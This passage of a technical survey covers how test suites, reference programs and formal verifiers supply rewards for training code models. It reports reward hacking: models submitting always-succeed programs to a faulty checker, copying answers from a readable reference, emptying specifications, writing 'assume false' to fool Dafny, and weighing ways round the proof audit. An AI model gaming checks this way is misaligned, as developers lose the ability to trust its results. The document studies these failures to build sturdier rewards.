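| 1 (easiest) | 96.4% | 79.5% | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 80.9% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 65.5% | 70.8% | 75.4% |
| 4 and above | 17.8% | 90.0% | 55.9% | 95.0% |

HARDTESTS is about as precise as TACO on the easiest problems and three times as precise on the hardest, but 44% of the programs it accepts on the hardest problems are still wrong. The recall figures in the bottom row are probably based on very few correct programs, since they are all multiples of five.

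Most of the improvement comes from inputs that a language model could not write out directly. With only the 10 inputs that GPT-4o wrote itself, precision on the hardest problems was 8.0%. The random and category-based generators raised it to 47.7%, and the hacking inputs raised it further to 55.9%. On problems of difficulty 2, the hacking inputs alone raised precision from 53.2% to 95.0% and lowered recall by only one percentage point.

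The same tests are more precise when a stronger model writes the programs. For programs by GPT-4o, HARDTESTS reached 82.4% precision on the hardest problems, which fits the formula because GPT-4o solves more of them. Precision also depends on the kinds of mistakes in the programs. He et al. found that 30.0% of the wrong programs by language models failed because they exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9% of those by people, and small test inputs cannot catch such programs.

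Zhou and colleagues got worse results for the same tests on 195,988 human submissions, half of them correct. HARDTESTS accepted 12.1% of the wrong programs and rejected 25.8% of the correct ones, a recall of about 74%, whereas He and colleagues had measured 93% on human submissions. CodeContests+ accepted 8.6% of the wrong programs and rejected 31.6% of the correct ones. Zhou and colleagues' own system had the lowest error rates, at 3.7% and 14.1%. The two evaluations used different samples of problems and submissions, and each team's own tests did best in its own comparison, so the true recall of HARDTESTS remains uncertain. If 2% of the candidates were correct, even the lowest of these error rates would give a precision of only 32%.

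### Whether better tests train better models

He et al. trained Qwen3-4B twice with GRPO on the same 5,000 or so problems, once with TACO's tests and once with HARDTESTS. They evaluated both trained models on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems.

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Trained with TACO | 36.95% | 57.14% |
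| Trained with HARDTESTS | 39.42% | 64.76% |

On single attempts, training with HARDTESTS raised the score by 0.94 points, about one problem out of 105. Its lead over TACO was 2.47 points, or between two and three problems. The HARDTESTS paper reports no margins of error, and differences this small could easily be chance. The lead within ten attempts is eight problems, which is harder to attribute to chance.

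Two experiments with other models had similar results. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the old and new CodeContests tests. The new tests raised its LiveCodeBench score from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium problems and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. The comparison somewhat favours the new tests, because Wang and colleagues trained on problems where those tests had proved accurate. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, added generated tests to CodeContests problems and trained Qwen 2.5 7B on them. The model solved 46.7% of held-out problems, compared with 43.5% when trained with the original tests. Their evaluation also included generated tests, so some of the gain may come from learning to pass such tests.

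*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, published in July 2026, found no such benefit. Its author preregistered the study, fixing the main analysis before collecting the data. The study used MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which has about 105 generated tests for each exercise. The author trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 exercises, with five runs on the original tests and five on the generated ones. All runs lasted 400 steps and differed only in the tests.

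The models trained on the original, leaky tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On 292 held-out problems, scored with the stricter tests, they finished only 0.20 points behind the models trained on the stricter tests. The 90% interval for this gap runs from −0.42 to +0.74, well inside the 1.5-point margin the author had set in advance. So the leaky tests inflated the training reward without detectably reducing the models' ability.

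The result does not rule out a modest loss from the leaky tests. Training raised scores on the two held-out sets by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+. If the loss were at the top of the interval, the leaky tests would have removed roughly a third of that gain. Because the model learned so little, even a considerable difference between the test suites would be hard to detect.

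The leak was also smaller than it first appeared. About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, but an audit of all 2,821 of these failures found that only 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed because of defects in the stricter tests or invalid inputs. Only about 7% of the rewards therefore went to programs the audit confirmed as wrong. TACO's tests accept wrong programs far more often on hard problems, where they also reject many correct ones. HARDTESTS reduces both kinds of error, so we cannot infer from its advantage in training how much harm the false positives did.

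The difference between the tasks probably matters more. MBPP exercises rarely demand an efficient algorithm, and the wrong programs that passed the leaky tests mostly had ordinary bugs of many different kinds. Samples from the untrained models already contained the same wrong outputs. On contest problems, a policy can exploit tests with small inputs by writing slow, brute-force programs, which those tests will reward almost every time. The policy will then fail any benchmark that enforces a time limit. Better tests should therefore help most on problems where efficiency counts, although nobody has yet tested this with the care of the preregistered study.

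The same study describes a way to find weak tests before training that takes little compute. The author sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. These counts predicted where false positives would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 exercises that this audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the tests of 18 exercises would remove about half of the false positives. The method requires a second, stricter set of tests.

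### When an existing program is the specification

In contest problems, the reference program stands in for a written description of the task, but for some other tasks an existing program defines what is correct. Someone who translates a program from C to Rust usually wants the new version to behave like the old one, including any oddities that users depend on. Chip designers often write a software model of a circuit before designing the circuit itself. A simulator can then feed the same signals to both and compare their outputs at each clock cycle. The tests must contain sequences of signals, because a circuit's output can depend on earlier inputs.

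Code optimisation is the clearest case, because the slow program supplies both the expected outputs and the time to beat. The usual reward is

reward = (old running time) / (new running time) if every test passes, and 0 otherwise

A correct program that runs three times as fast as the original gets a reward of 3, and an unchanged copy gets 1. A program that fails even one test gets no reward, however fast it is.

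Requiring every test to pass is essential. Chambon and colleagues compared several ways of combining speed and correctness when a model writes contest solutions from scratch. They measured speed against human solutions to the same problem. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the faster half |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% |
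| Correctness only, with added tests | 46.9% | 20.6% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% |
| Speed added to correctness | 35.8% | 25.4% |
| Paid only if correct and in the fastest 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% |

A model rewarded only for speed stopped producing correct programs. Adding a speed score to a correctness score also worked poorly, because a fast but wrong program still earned part of the reward. When the reward required both, the model wrote much faster programs and was about as accurate as when rewarded only for correctness.

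The best reward in this comparison was all or nothing. A reward that rose smoothly with speed kept accuracy at 47.6%, but only 24.3% of programs were both correct and in the faster half. Chambon and colleagues attribute this to timing noise. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so a small delay elsewhere on the machine could change the result. When they reran unchanged programs on machines that were also running the training, their speed rankings moved by 41 percentile points on average. They therefore wrote larger tests and timed the programs on separate machines.

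A reward can teach the wrong behaviour even when its tests and timing are accurate. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) used the reward above to train Qwen3-1.7B to speed up slow C++ programs, measuring running time in a simulated processor to eliminate noise. At first, 74.4% of the model's rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. GRPO taught the model to copy its input. More than 98% of its programs were then correct, but the average reward settled just below 1, and even the best of 1,024 attempts was no faster than the original.

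The tests correctly accepted the copy, since it is equivalent to the original. The model copied because a copy always earns a reward of 1, while a rewrite that triples the speed but works only one time in ten earns 0.3 on average.

TailRL, a method by Ramasubramanian and colleagues, changes how rewards become advantages. It gives out one unit of credit per unit of reward, and splits the credit at each reward level equally among the rollouts that exceed that level. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts are wrong, three are copies that earn 1, and one is a fast, correct program that earns 3. Four rollouts share the credit for the levels from 0 to 1, so each gets 0.25. The fast program alone gets the 2 units for the levels from 1 to 3, for a total of 2.25. After subtracting the group's average, the advantage is about +0.06 for each copy and +2.06 for the fast program. The ordinary method, which subtracts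 the average from the raw rewards, would give about +0.63 and +2.63. The fast program's advantage is 33 times that of a copy under TailRL, but only about 4 times under the ordinary method.

With TailRL, the average reward during training reached 2.92, and the best of 1,024 attempts on held-out programs was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original. The model also wrote more wrong programs than the one that had learned to copy. That is acceptable if a developer can run many attempts and keep the fastest one that passes the tests, but the developer then relies on the tests to reject every wrong program.

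A test suite that is good enough for training a model to write correct programs may be too weak for training it to write fast ones. With a reward of 1 or 0, a wrong program that passes the tests earns no more than a correct one, but with a speedup reward it can earn more, because leaving out necessary work makes a program faster. For example, if the tests never include an empty list, a program without the code to handle one will still pass and may run faster.

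## Where known-correct programs come from and how far they can be trusted

A reward based on a reference program inherits that program's mistakes, so how far a developer can trust the reward depends on the evidence that the reference is correct.

### What "known-correct" can mean

The weakest evidence that a program is correct is that an expert wrote it. The author may have misread the task or forgotten an unusual case, and nobody else has checked. The faulty reference solutions in HumanEval are an example.

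Acceptance by a contest judge, the software that marks submissions on a programming site, is stronger evidence because the judge runs the program on hidden tests. An accepted program can still fail on an input those tests miss, and acceptance covers only inputs within the problem's limits. For example, a program that correctly adds 100,000 numbers may fail on ten million because the total no longer fits in the memory set aside for it.

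A developer can also run several programs and trust an output only when they agree. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, did this while training a model to write tests for contest problems. They used an input only if at least five reference programs ran successfully on it and gave the same output. This catches one programmer's mistake only if the programs are independent. If five programs are each wrong on 1% of inputs and their errors are independent, all five are wrong on the same input about once in ten billion. If they all derive from one published solution and share its errors, that rises to 1%. Liang and colleagues removed identical copies, but lightly edited ones would remain.

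Agreement also does not show that an input is valid, since five programs may all print 0 for an empty list that the problem rules out.

Even an imperfect reference program is much better than none. Liang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, to write five tests per problem from the description alone. Only 28.59% of the requested tests had a valid input and the right expected output. These correct tests exposed 12.23% of a set of wrong programs. If a reference program had computed the expected outputs, the model's inputs would have exposed 24.06%.

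The strongest evidence that a program is correct is a proof. A formal verifier, such as Verus for Rust programs, checks that a program meets its specification on every permitted input. But the specification may be wrong or incomplete, and it usually leaves out running time. Verus also has commands that make it accept a property without proof, so anyone who relies on the result has to forbid them.

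### A reference that marked correct work wrong

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference program that failed silently. Terminal agents are language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Each training environment contains instructions, files and a checker. The example comes from TMax, a public collection of about 15,000 synthetic environments.

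The task was to write a C program that finds the latest video frame at or before a given time and reports how much data that frame takes up. The checker compared the agent's program with a reference program, which read the frames in the order the file stores them and ran a binary search on their timestamps. Binary search works only on a sorted list, but compressed video often stores frames out of timestamp order because some frames are encoded as differences from later ones.

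Suppose a file stores frames with timestamps 0, 3, 1 and 2, in that order, and the query is 3.5. The right answer is the frame at 3. A typical binary search first checks timestamp 1, moves right because 1 is below 3.5, checks 2, and returns 2 without checking 3.

The agent sorted the timestamps before searching. For the query 2.6755, it correctly chose the frame at 2.6 and gave its size as 120. The reference answer was 97, so the agent's reward was 0.

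This error is worse than an ordinary false negative, which mostly slows learning. An agent that skips the sorting would match the reference and earn the full reward, so training would favour the bug. A second, independently written reference might have exposed the problem. A short check might also have exposed it, by testing whether the chosen timestamp is no later than the query and no other timestamp lies between them.

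Another TMax reference, a program for comparing software version numbers, reported success in every test the agent tried, even for plainly false comparisons. The agent submitted a program that always reports success and earned a reward of 1. In a different TMax environment, the task was to recover three constants from a voice recording. The reference was correct, but the agent could read it and copied the constants from it.

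To find such defects, Yao and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each environment's instructions, checker and setup files without running them. It judged only 35.8% of environments to be sound. The most common defect it found, in 40.4% of environments, was a checker that could pass work that did not solve the task. GPT-5.4 then attempted each remaining environment twice, and Yao and colleagues dropped those it never solved, which left about 3,500. Dropping unsolved environments should remove some with faulty references, because correct work fails in them, but it also removes sound tasks that are merely hard.

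The screening makes mistakes too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 judged 120 of the environments without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. It agreed on 94 of the 105 that GPT-5.4 had called defective but on only 6 of the 15 it had called sound, so the filtered set probably still contains many flawed environments.

Reinforcement learning on the filtered set nevertheless improved models more than the full TMax collection did. For models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the gains were on average 106% larger on one benchmark of terminal tasks and 30% larger on another. The figures for the full collection come from TMax's own report, and the training setups differed slightly.

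An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 12.5 on four benchmarks before reinforcement learning, 17.7 after training on 3,500 random TMax environments, and 19.4 after training on the filtered ones. Most of the improvement therefore did not require filtering. The full method also penalised agents for repeating commands, so filtering may explain only part of the remaining 1.7 points.

### What one verified program supplies

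A proof would have exposed the error in the video program, because the specification of a verified binary search must require a sorted list, and the verifier rejects any program that calls the search without proving that its list is sorted. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,006 verified Rust programs for problems from the programming sites LeetCode and Codeforces. Each problem comes with a specification, a program accepted by the site's judge, and a proof accepted by Verus.

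A known-correct program for LeetCode problem 34, for example, takes a sorted list and a target number and returns the target's first and last positions, or [−1, −1] if the target is absent.

A checker can use the specification to test any proposed output without a stored answer, as with a Countdown puzzle. The precondition defines which inputs are allowed (here, the list must be sorted), and the postcondition defines what the output must satisfy. For the list [5, 7, 7, 7, 9] and the target 7, counting positions from 0, the output [1, 3] is right because positions 1 and 3 contain 7, position 0 contains something smaller, and position 4 contains something larger. Xie and colleagues wrote a tool, Post2Exe, that turns postconditions into runnable programs and handles 854 of the 1,006. Most of the others involve claims that a program cannot easily test, such as those about infinitely many values.

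A known-correct program supplies the expected outputs for new inputs. Xie and colleagues had a language model write input generators, along with proofs that every generated input meets the precondition, which HARDTESTGEN's validator lacks. They then ran the verified programs on these inputs to get the outputs, producing an average of 246 tests per problem.

The proof for problem 34 can help with other proofs. The solution narrows its search with two markers, *lo* and *hi*. The central step of the proof is a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats: every number before *lo* is smaller than the target, and every number from *hi* onwards is at least as large. If the target is present, the markers meet at its first position. With small changes, the same invariant works for many other binary searches. Xie and colleagues wrote the first 91 solutions and proofs by hand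 and turned them into a library of reusable lemmas and templates. A coding agent used this library to draft the other 915, and experts reviewed each one and finished some of the proofs.

### When the specification accepts wrong answers

Proving that a correct program meets its specification shows that the specification accepts that program's outputs, but the specification may also accept wrong outputs.

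To look for such gaps, Xie and colleagues made negative tests, which pair a valid input with a wrong output. They got the wrong outputs by mutation, making small changes to something correct. A language model wrote five subtly broken versions of each program, and another tool made mechanical changes, such as swapping one operator for another. Finally, they altered correct outputs directly, for example by adding 1 or reversing a list. The median problem has 2,610 negative tests, and a complete postcondition should reject them all.

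Sixty postconditions accepted at least one wrong output. For problem 34, an early postcondition had rules for outputs of −1 and for outputs of 0 or more, but none for other negative numbers, so it accepted [−9, −8] when the target was in the list. A program could have returned [−9, −8] whenever it found the target, and Verus would have accepted a proof that it was correct. Xie and colleagues fixed this by requiring each number in the output to be −1 or at least 0.

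Manual review found 13 more incomplete postconditions among those that Post2Exe could not convert. In total, 132 specifications (13.1%) needed correction, including those with other errors. Some postconditions may still be incomplete, because a negative test reveals the problem only if the postcondition accepts that test's wrong output.

A specification can also be too strict. Xie and colleagues treat the proof as evidence that the specification accepts correct behaviour. This follows if each input has exactly one correct output. If there are several, the proof shows only that the specification accepts the one this program returns, and the specification may still reject other correct programs. They use expert review as a safeguard.

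The word "verified" therefore means little without the specification. When Xie and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write the specification, program and proof for problem 34, it wrote a correct program but proved only that the output contains two numbers, and Verus accepted the proof.

### How many verified programs there are

Xie and colleagues compare VeriContest with earlier collections, including DafnyBench, VERINA, CLEVER and VERICODING. Dafny, like Lean, is a language with its own formal verifier.

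| Collection | Problems | Language | What a model must write | Proofs supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | 782 | Dafny | Proofs for existing programs | Yes |
| VERINA | 189 | Lean | Specifications, programs and proofs | No |
| CLEVER | 161 | Lean | Specifications, programs and proofs | No |
| VERICODING | 12,504 | Several | Programs and proofs | No |
| VeriContest | 1,006 | Rust | Specifications, programs and proofs | Yes |

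VERICODING is by far the largest collection, but its size is measured in problems rather than verified programs. Without a proof, a specification may be impossible to meet, so a policy may train on a problem that has no solution. The collections in the comparison that supply proofs together contain fewer than 4,000 problems, while HARDTESTS alone has tests for 26,600.

All five collections in the table are benchmarks. Xie and colleagues also offer VeriContest as training data, although their experiments only evaluate existing models. A developer who trains on one of these collections can no longer use it as a fair test, which matters because the supply is small.

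### Reasoning problems made by running code

Even a pointless or faulty program can produce problems with reliable answers. If the question is what the program outputs for a given input, running it gives the right answer.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model entirely on problems of this kind that the model wrote itself. Each problem starts from a program, an input and the output that Python produces, and asks for one of the three. For example, the program might add up the squares of a number's digits, so that the input 34 gives the output 9 + 16 = 25.

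- **Deduction:** the model sees the program and the input 34 and must predict 25.
- **Abduction:** the model sees the program and the output 25 and must find an input. The answers 34, 43 and 5 are all right, so the checker runs the program on the proposed input and compares the output with 25.
- **Induction:** the model sees a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and must write a program. The checker runs it on all the pairs, including the hidden half.

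Before using a program, the system checks that it runs without errors and doesn't use any software package on a list of risky ones. It also runs each program twice to check that the output doesn't change. Two runs don't guarantee this, since a program that outputs the result of a random coin flip passes half the time. Induction is checked with tests, so an incorrect program can still pass if the tests miss its errors.

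The same model proposes and solves the problems, and it earns rewards for both. A solution earns 1 if it is right. A proposed problem earns 1 minus the share of attempts that solve it, or nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the proposer earns 0.75. This favours hard problems that the model can sometimes solve, and it helps avoid groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail, which provide no training signal.

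Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues' method of training a model on problems it makes itself, raised the average score of a programming-specialised Qwen2.5-7B on programming and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of that size, trained on 57,000 human-selected problems, scored 48.6, but it started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B, from which Absolute Zero reached only about 46.8. On Llama-3.1-8B, Absolute Zero raised the average from 16.0 to 19.2, while training on human-selected problems raised it to 20.5. Self-made problems therefore came close to human-selected ones but did not beat them when the starting model was the same. Qwen models can improve on mathematics benchmarks even with random rewards, so the smaller gain on Llama is probably the safer guide to how much the method helps.

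The policy chooses the questions, which Python then answers independently. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested whether this lets a model go beyond what it could already do. It compared two Absolute Zero models with the models they were trained from, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. The trained models did better when k was small and the original models did better when k was large, although the difference at large k was not statistically significant. This pattern suggests sharpening, in which training raises the probability of solutions the model could already find.

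Chae and colleagues also argue mathematically that the method cannot produce solutions to which the original model gives zero probability. This rules out little, because a language model normally gives almost any text some probability. Their experiments are better evidence, but they cover only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The proposed problems did become harder during training, so the method at least keeps supplying problems of useful difficulty.

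*LongZero* (Wan and Chen, 2026) extends the idea to long texts, where no program can compute the answer. The model first writes a question, its answer and the supporting facts in a short outline about an invented world. It then spreads the facts over eight long documents, and a program keeps the question only if the documents contain the answer. In a second type of task, the model must repeat, for example, the fourth of several similar poems it wrote earlier. The right answer is certain because a program arranges the poems.

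The answers about invented worlds are less reliable than Python's. Two documents may contradict each other, and Wan and Chen found that questions the model always got wrong were often defective. They therefore kept only the questions it sometimes answered correctly, which made up 13% to 18% of the total. Training raised the average score on five benchmarks from 54.68 to 57.42 for one model and from 44.63 to 45.66 for another. Both final scores were less than a point higher than those from training on questions built from existing texts.

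### What the collections leave out

The methods that give the most certain answers cover the narrowest range of software. Xie and colleagues considered 3,106 LeetCode problems and rejected 69.3% before attempting a solution. Across LeetCode and the other site they used, the main reasons for rejection were language features that Verus does not support, such as calculations with decimals, and complex data structures, such as priority queues. Many of the problems they attempted and then abandoned required proving that a method always finds the best possible solution. Hard problems fell from 23.7% of the initial LeetCode problems to 8.4% of those in the finished collection.

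VeriContest also leaves out operating systems, programs that run across several machines, and large multi-file projects. Absolute Zero excludes programs whose output varies between runs. Liang and colleagues excluded problems with more than one right output. The TMax environments include servers, log files and video, which are closer to everyday software work, but their references and checkers are often faulty. A policy trained only on the most reliable references would practise mainly on short, self-contained algorithms.

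Licensing limits the supply further. Public solutions on a contest site still belong to their authors, and the site's terms may restrict copying. Xie and colleagues left out LeetCode's paid problems. When a model writes its own programs, as in Absolute Zero, there is little need to collect other people's code.

Public problems also create a risk of contamination. Xie and colleagues searched 2.7 million public Rust files for sequences of ten words or symbols from VeriContest. On average, 28.1% of the sequences in a program appeared in those files, compared with 6.1% for specifications and 0.7% for proofs. The search would miss a reworded solution or one in another language, and LeetCode solutions are widely available in Python and C++.

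Contamination can make a problem useless for training, because a policy that has memorized the solution succeeds on every attempt and learns nothing. The same happens when a policy is good enough at programming to solve the problem every time. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, solved 97.51% of VeriContest's problems in one attempt when it only had to write the program, but succeeded on 13.82% when it had to prove that a supplied program met its specification. A model of that strength therefore has far more to learn from the proofs.

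## Machine-checked proofs as a reward for code

A formal verifier can supply the reward directly. The policy submits a program with a proof that it meets its specification, and the verifier checks the proof without stored answers, tests or a reference program. The result comes from outside the policy, but what it shows about the program depends on who wrote the specification and how strict it is.

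### What the verifier has to prove

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, illustrate the parts of a verified program with Find, which searches an array a for a value x and returns a position i. The specification has three clauses:

- i is at least 0 and at most the length of the array.
- If i is less than the length, a[i] equals x.
- No position before i contains x.

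Together they require i to be the first position of x, or the length of the array if x is absent. The implementation starts at i = 0 and adds 1 to i until a[i] is x or i reaches the end of the array, then returns.

The third part is the proof annotations, which are hints for the verifier. Find needs two annotations, both loop invariants: i stays between 0 and the array's length, and no position before i contains x. An array can have any length, so the verifier cannot check every pass of the loop in turn. Instead, it checks one arbitrary pass, assuming only the invariants about the earlier passes.

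The verifier then has several proof obligations. The invariants must hold at the start, which they do because no position comes before 0. Each pass must preserve them. If a pass does not return, a[i] is not x, so the second invariant still holds after i grows by 1. When the program returns, the three clauses must follow from the invariants. The verifier must also show that a[i] never reads outside the array and that the loop ends. It sends these obligations to an SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical formulas can be true.

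Without the second invariant, Find would still be correct, but the verifier could not prove the third clause and would reject the program. The typical false negative of this method is a correct program rejected because its proof is incomplete.

A faulty version of Find that returns the last position of x would pass thousands of tests if x appeared at most once in each. But no proof of the third clause exists for this version, because its output violates the clause when the array is [7, 4, 7] and x is 7.

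Real test suites have such gaps too. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for 500 reported issues in Python projects, and 85.0% of the patches passed the projects' tests. A language model then wrote new tests to find inputs on which a passing patch differed from the human fix. After these tests, 58.2% of all the patches still passed, so nearly a third of those that had passed the projects' tests behaved differently from the human fix on some input. Some of these differences may be harmless, since an issue report rarely specifies the correct behavior for every input.

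### Partial credit for an unfinished proof

Ma, Zhang and colleagues train models on two tasks. In annotation repair, the model receives a specification and a correct implementation and writes the annotations. In code generation, it receives only the specification and writes both the program and the proof. It has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read the error messages and revise. The whole sequence counts as one rollout, and the reward is based on the best submission, with small deductions for wasted turns.

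A reward of 1 for a complete proof and 0 for anything else would give no training signal when every rollout in a group fails. Ma and colleagues therefore use the verifier's error messages, which list the obligations it could not prove. They sort obligations into five categories, count how many of each the problem contains (N), and count the failures in a submission (e). The proved share of category c is

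r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c

and the obligation ratio Ω is the weighted average of these shares over the categories that the problem contains:

Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c

| Task | Postconditions | Preconditions | Safety | Loop invariants | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Annotation repair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

Safety covers errors such as reading outside an array. The environment fixes the counts before the policy starts, so it cannot earn credit by adding trivially true invariants.

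For annotation repair, some of the obligations are hidden probes. Each probe is an annotation from a reference proof that the policy never sees. The environment inserts it into the submission as a separate assertion and tests whether the policy's annotations are strong enough to prove it. If the environment inserted it as a loop invariant instead, the verifier could assume the probe while checking it, and even empty annotations would pass most probes. Ma and colleagues also drop probes that the verifier can prove without any annotations, which removes about two thirds of the probes on DafnyBench. Most DafnyBench problems then have none, so the probes mainly help with the harder problems.

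An integrity audit then looks for two kinds of cheating. The specification check compares every clause with the original and fails the submission if the policy has weakened, strengthened, removed or added one. The proof check looks for commands that make the verifier accept a claim without proof, such as Dafny's "assume". The score of a submission is

s = Ω − 1 (if the specification check fails) − 3 (if the proof check fails) + 2 (if the program verifies and passes both checks)

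A rollout that never submits anything gets −1.5.

### One score worked by hand

In one logged rollout, the policy had to annotate a program that decides whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. The program counts occurrences as it goes and sets its answer to true whenever the count is 1. The logged scores match a problem with one postcondition and two invariant obligations, so the weights add up to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

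The policy first claimed that the count never exceeds 1, which is false if the value occurs twice. The verifier reported one failed invariant and a failed postcondition, so

Ω = (0.5 × 0 + 1 × ½) / 1.5 = 0.33

On its second attempt, the policy replaced the false claim with the invariant that the answer is true exactly when the count is 1. Only the postcondition failed, and Ω rose to 1/1.5 = 0.67. The third attempt added an assertion that would complete the argument, but the verifier could not prove it. No counted obligation failed, so Ω was 1, but the attempt did not earn the bonus. The fourth attempt stated explicitly that the search had now covered the whole array. The verifier accepted the program, which scored 1 + 2 = 3.

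The table compares this result with other outcomes.

| Submission | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full proof, specification intact | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Altered specification | 0.4 − 1 | −0.6 |
| Nothing submitted | fixed penalty | −1.5 |
| Assumed proof | 1 − 3 | −2 |

The altered specification comes from another log, in which the policy submitted an essentially empty program. Dafny reported success because there was nothing left to prove. In a third log, the specification required a whole number whose square lies strictly between 4 and 8. No such number exists, so the policy wrote "assume false", from which anything follows, and Dafny again reported success. That submission scored −3 because it also failed the specification check. On its next turn, the policy considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass. The proof check protects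 only against commands on its list of forbidden commands.

Partial credit can rank a wrong program above one with a correct algorithm. In a fourth log, the task was to find two numbers in an unsorted array that add up to a target. The policy's first program moved inwards from both ends, a method that works only on sorted arrays, yet Ω was 1. Its third program used a correct search but lacked the loop invariants, and Ω was 0.67. The first program scored higher because Dafny reports a false invariant as an error but still assumes it when checking the code after the loop, so the program's false invariants led Dafny to accept the postcondition. The errors for the invariants themselves did not lower Ω, because in code generation the policy's annotations are not among the problem's obligations.

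The bonus keeps the reward for such a program well below that for a full proof. But if no rollout in a group verifies, GRPO's division by σ magnifies the remaining differences in reward. Four rollouts at 1 and four at 0.67 get advantages of +1 and −1, the same as four full proofs and four failures would get under a pass-or-fail reward. Partial credit could therefore reinforce the wrong behavior on the hardest problems. There is little sign that it did in these experiments, since the training reward and the share of held-out problems verified rose together.

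### What training achieved

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model. For code generation they added a proof specialist, a copy of the model that they had trained to repair annotations and then frozen. The specialist rewrites the annotations of every submission, and the policy receives the higher of the scores for the original and rewritten versions. The rewritten proof must pass the same verifier and audit, so a poor specialist cannot make a wrong program verify.

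The table gives the share of held-out DafnyBench problems that the 35-billion-parameter model verified.

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Partial credit, audit and bonus | 76.7% | 93.5% |

In code generation, the model trained with the full reward solved 28 more of the 124 problems than the one trained with the pass-or-fail reward. In annotation repair, the difference was two problems out of 129. Partial credit seems to matter most when the policy must write both the program and the proof. Fine-tuning may have done badly partly because it taught the model to write a finished proof in a single attempt, while the evaluation rewarded revision. All the scores are somewhat inflated, because Ma and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint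 using the same held-out problems on which they scored it.

The specialist accounts for 4.8 of the 93.5 points. Smaller models improved less. The 14-billion-parameter model went from 41.8% to 50.0% in code generation. The model trained on Dafny also improved in a language absent from its training, going from 17.2% to 36.6% on a set of Rust programs checked with Verus.

Training also reduced tampering with specifications. Before training, 10% to 45% of DafnyBench submissions failed the audit, depending on the model. After training, the failure rate for the largest model was nearly zero.

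Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment on *SWE-Proof*, which supplies a formal specification for each of its 500 issues. For an issue in which the plotting library Matplotlib cut off histograms at the edge, the specification requires the plot's bounding box to fit tightly around every point. The policy writes a separate program that models the repair, and Nagini, a verifier for Python, checks it. The share of held-out problems verified rose from 56.3% to 100% in code generation and from 3.1% to 68.8% in annotation repair. These percentages are all multiples of 1/32, and except for 100%, none matches a whole number of the 109 and 58 held-out problems. They probably come from smaller samples, which makes the perfect score less certain.

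A verified model of a repair does not fix the project itself, so in a further experiment the policy had to submit both the verified program and a patch to the real code. The share of held-out issues whose patch passed the project's tests, which the policy never saw, rose from 59.6% to 72.5%.

This rise cannot be credited to proofs alone, because the training reward also included the results of the hidden tests on the training issues, with a bonus of 3 for a patch that passed them all. Ma and colleagues compared runs with and without the specialist, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of requiring a proof. Without the specialist, the share of issues resolved went from 62.4% to a best value of 68.8%, with no significant trend (p = 0.67). Each measurement has a standard error of about four points. The experiment shows that a model can learn to write proofs and patches together, but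 not how much the proofs helped with the patches.

### When the specification demands too little

The incomplete postconditions in VeriContest illustrate the main objection to this kind of reward, which is that a proof shows only that the code meets the specification. In the extreme case, the specification is vacuous and every program meets it.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) treats a specification as the set of input-output pairs it allows. A specification allows a pair if the input breaks the precondition or the output satisfies the postcondition. In Dafny, the postcondition "ensures true" allows every pair. So does the precondition "requires false", because no input satisfies it. The verifier checks only that the program's own input-output pairs are in the allowed set.

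Incomplete specifications are harder to spot. If a program should return the largest number in a list, a natural postcondition is that the result is at least as large as every element. That allows 100 as the answer for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], because nothing requires the result to be in the list. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) gives an example of an incomplete specification written by a language model. The task required pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1, but the specification only ruled out pairs where both numbers were even, so it accepted 3 and 6.

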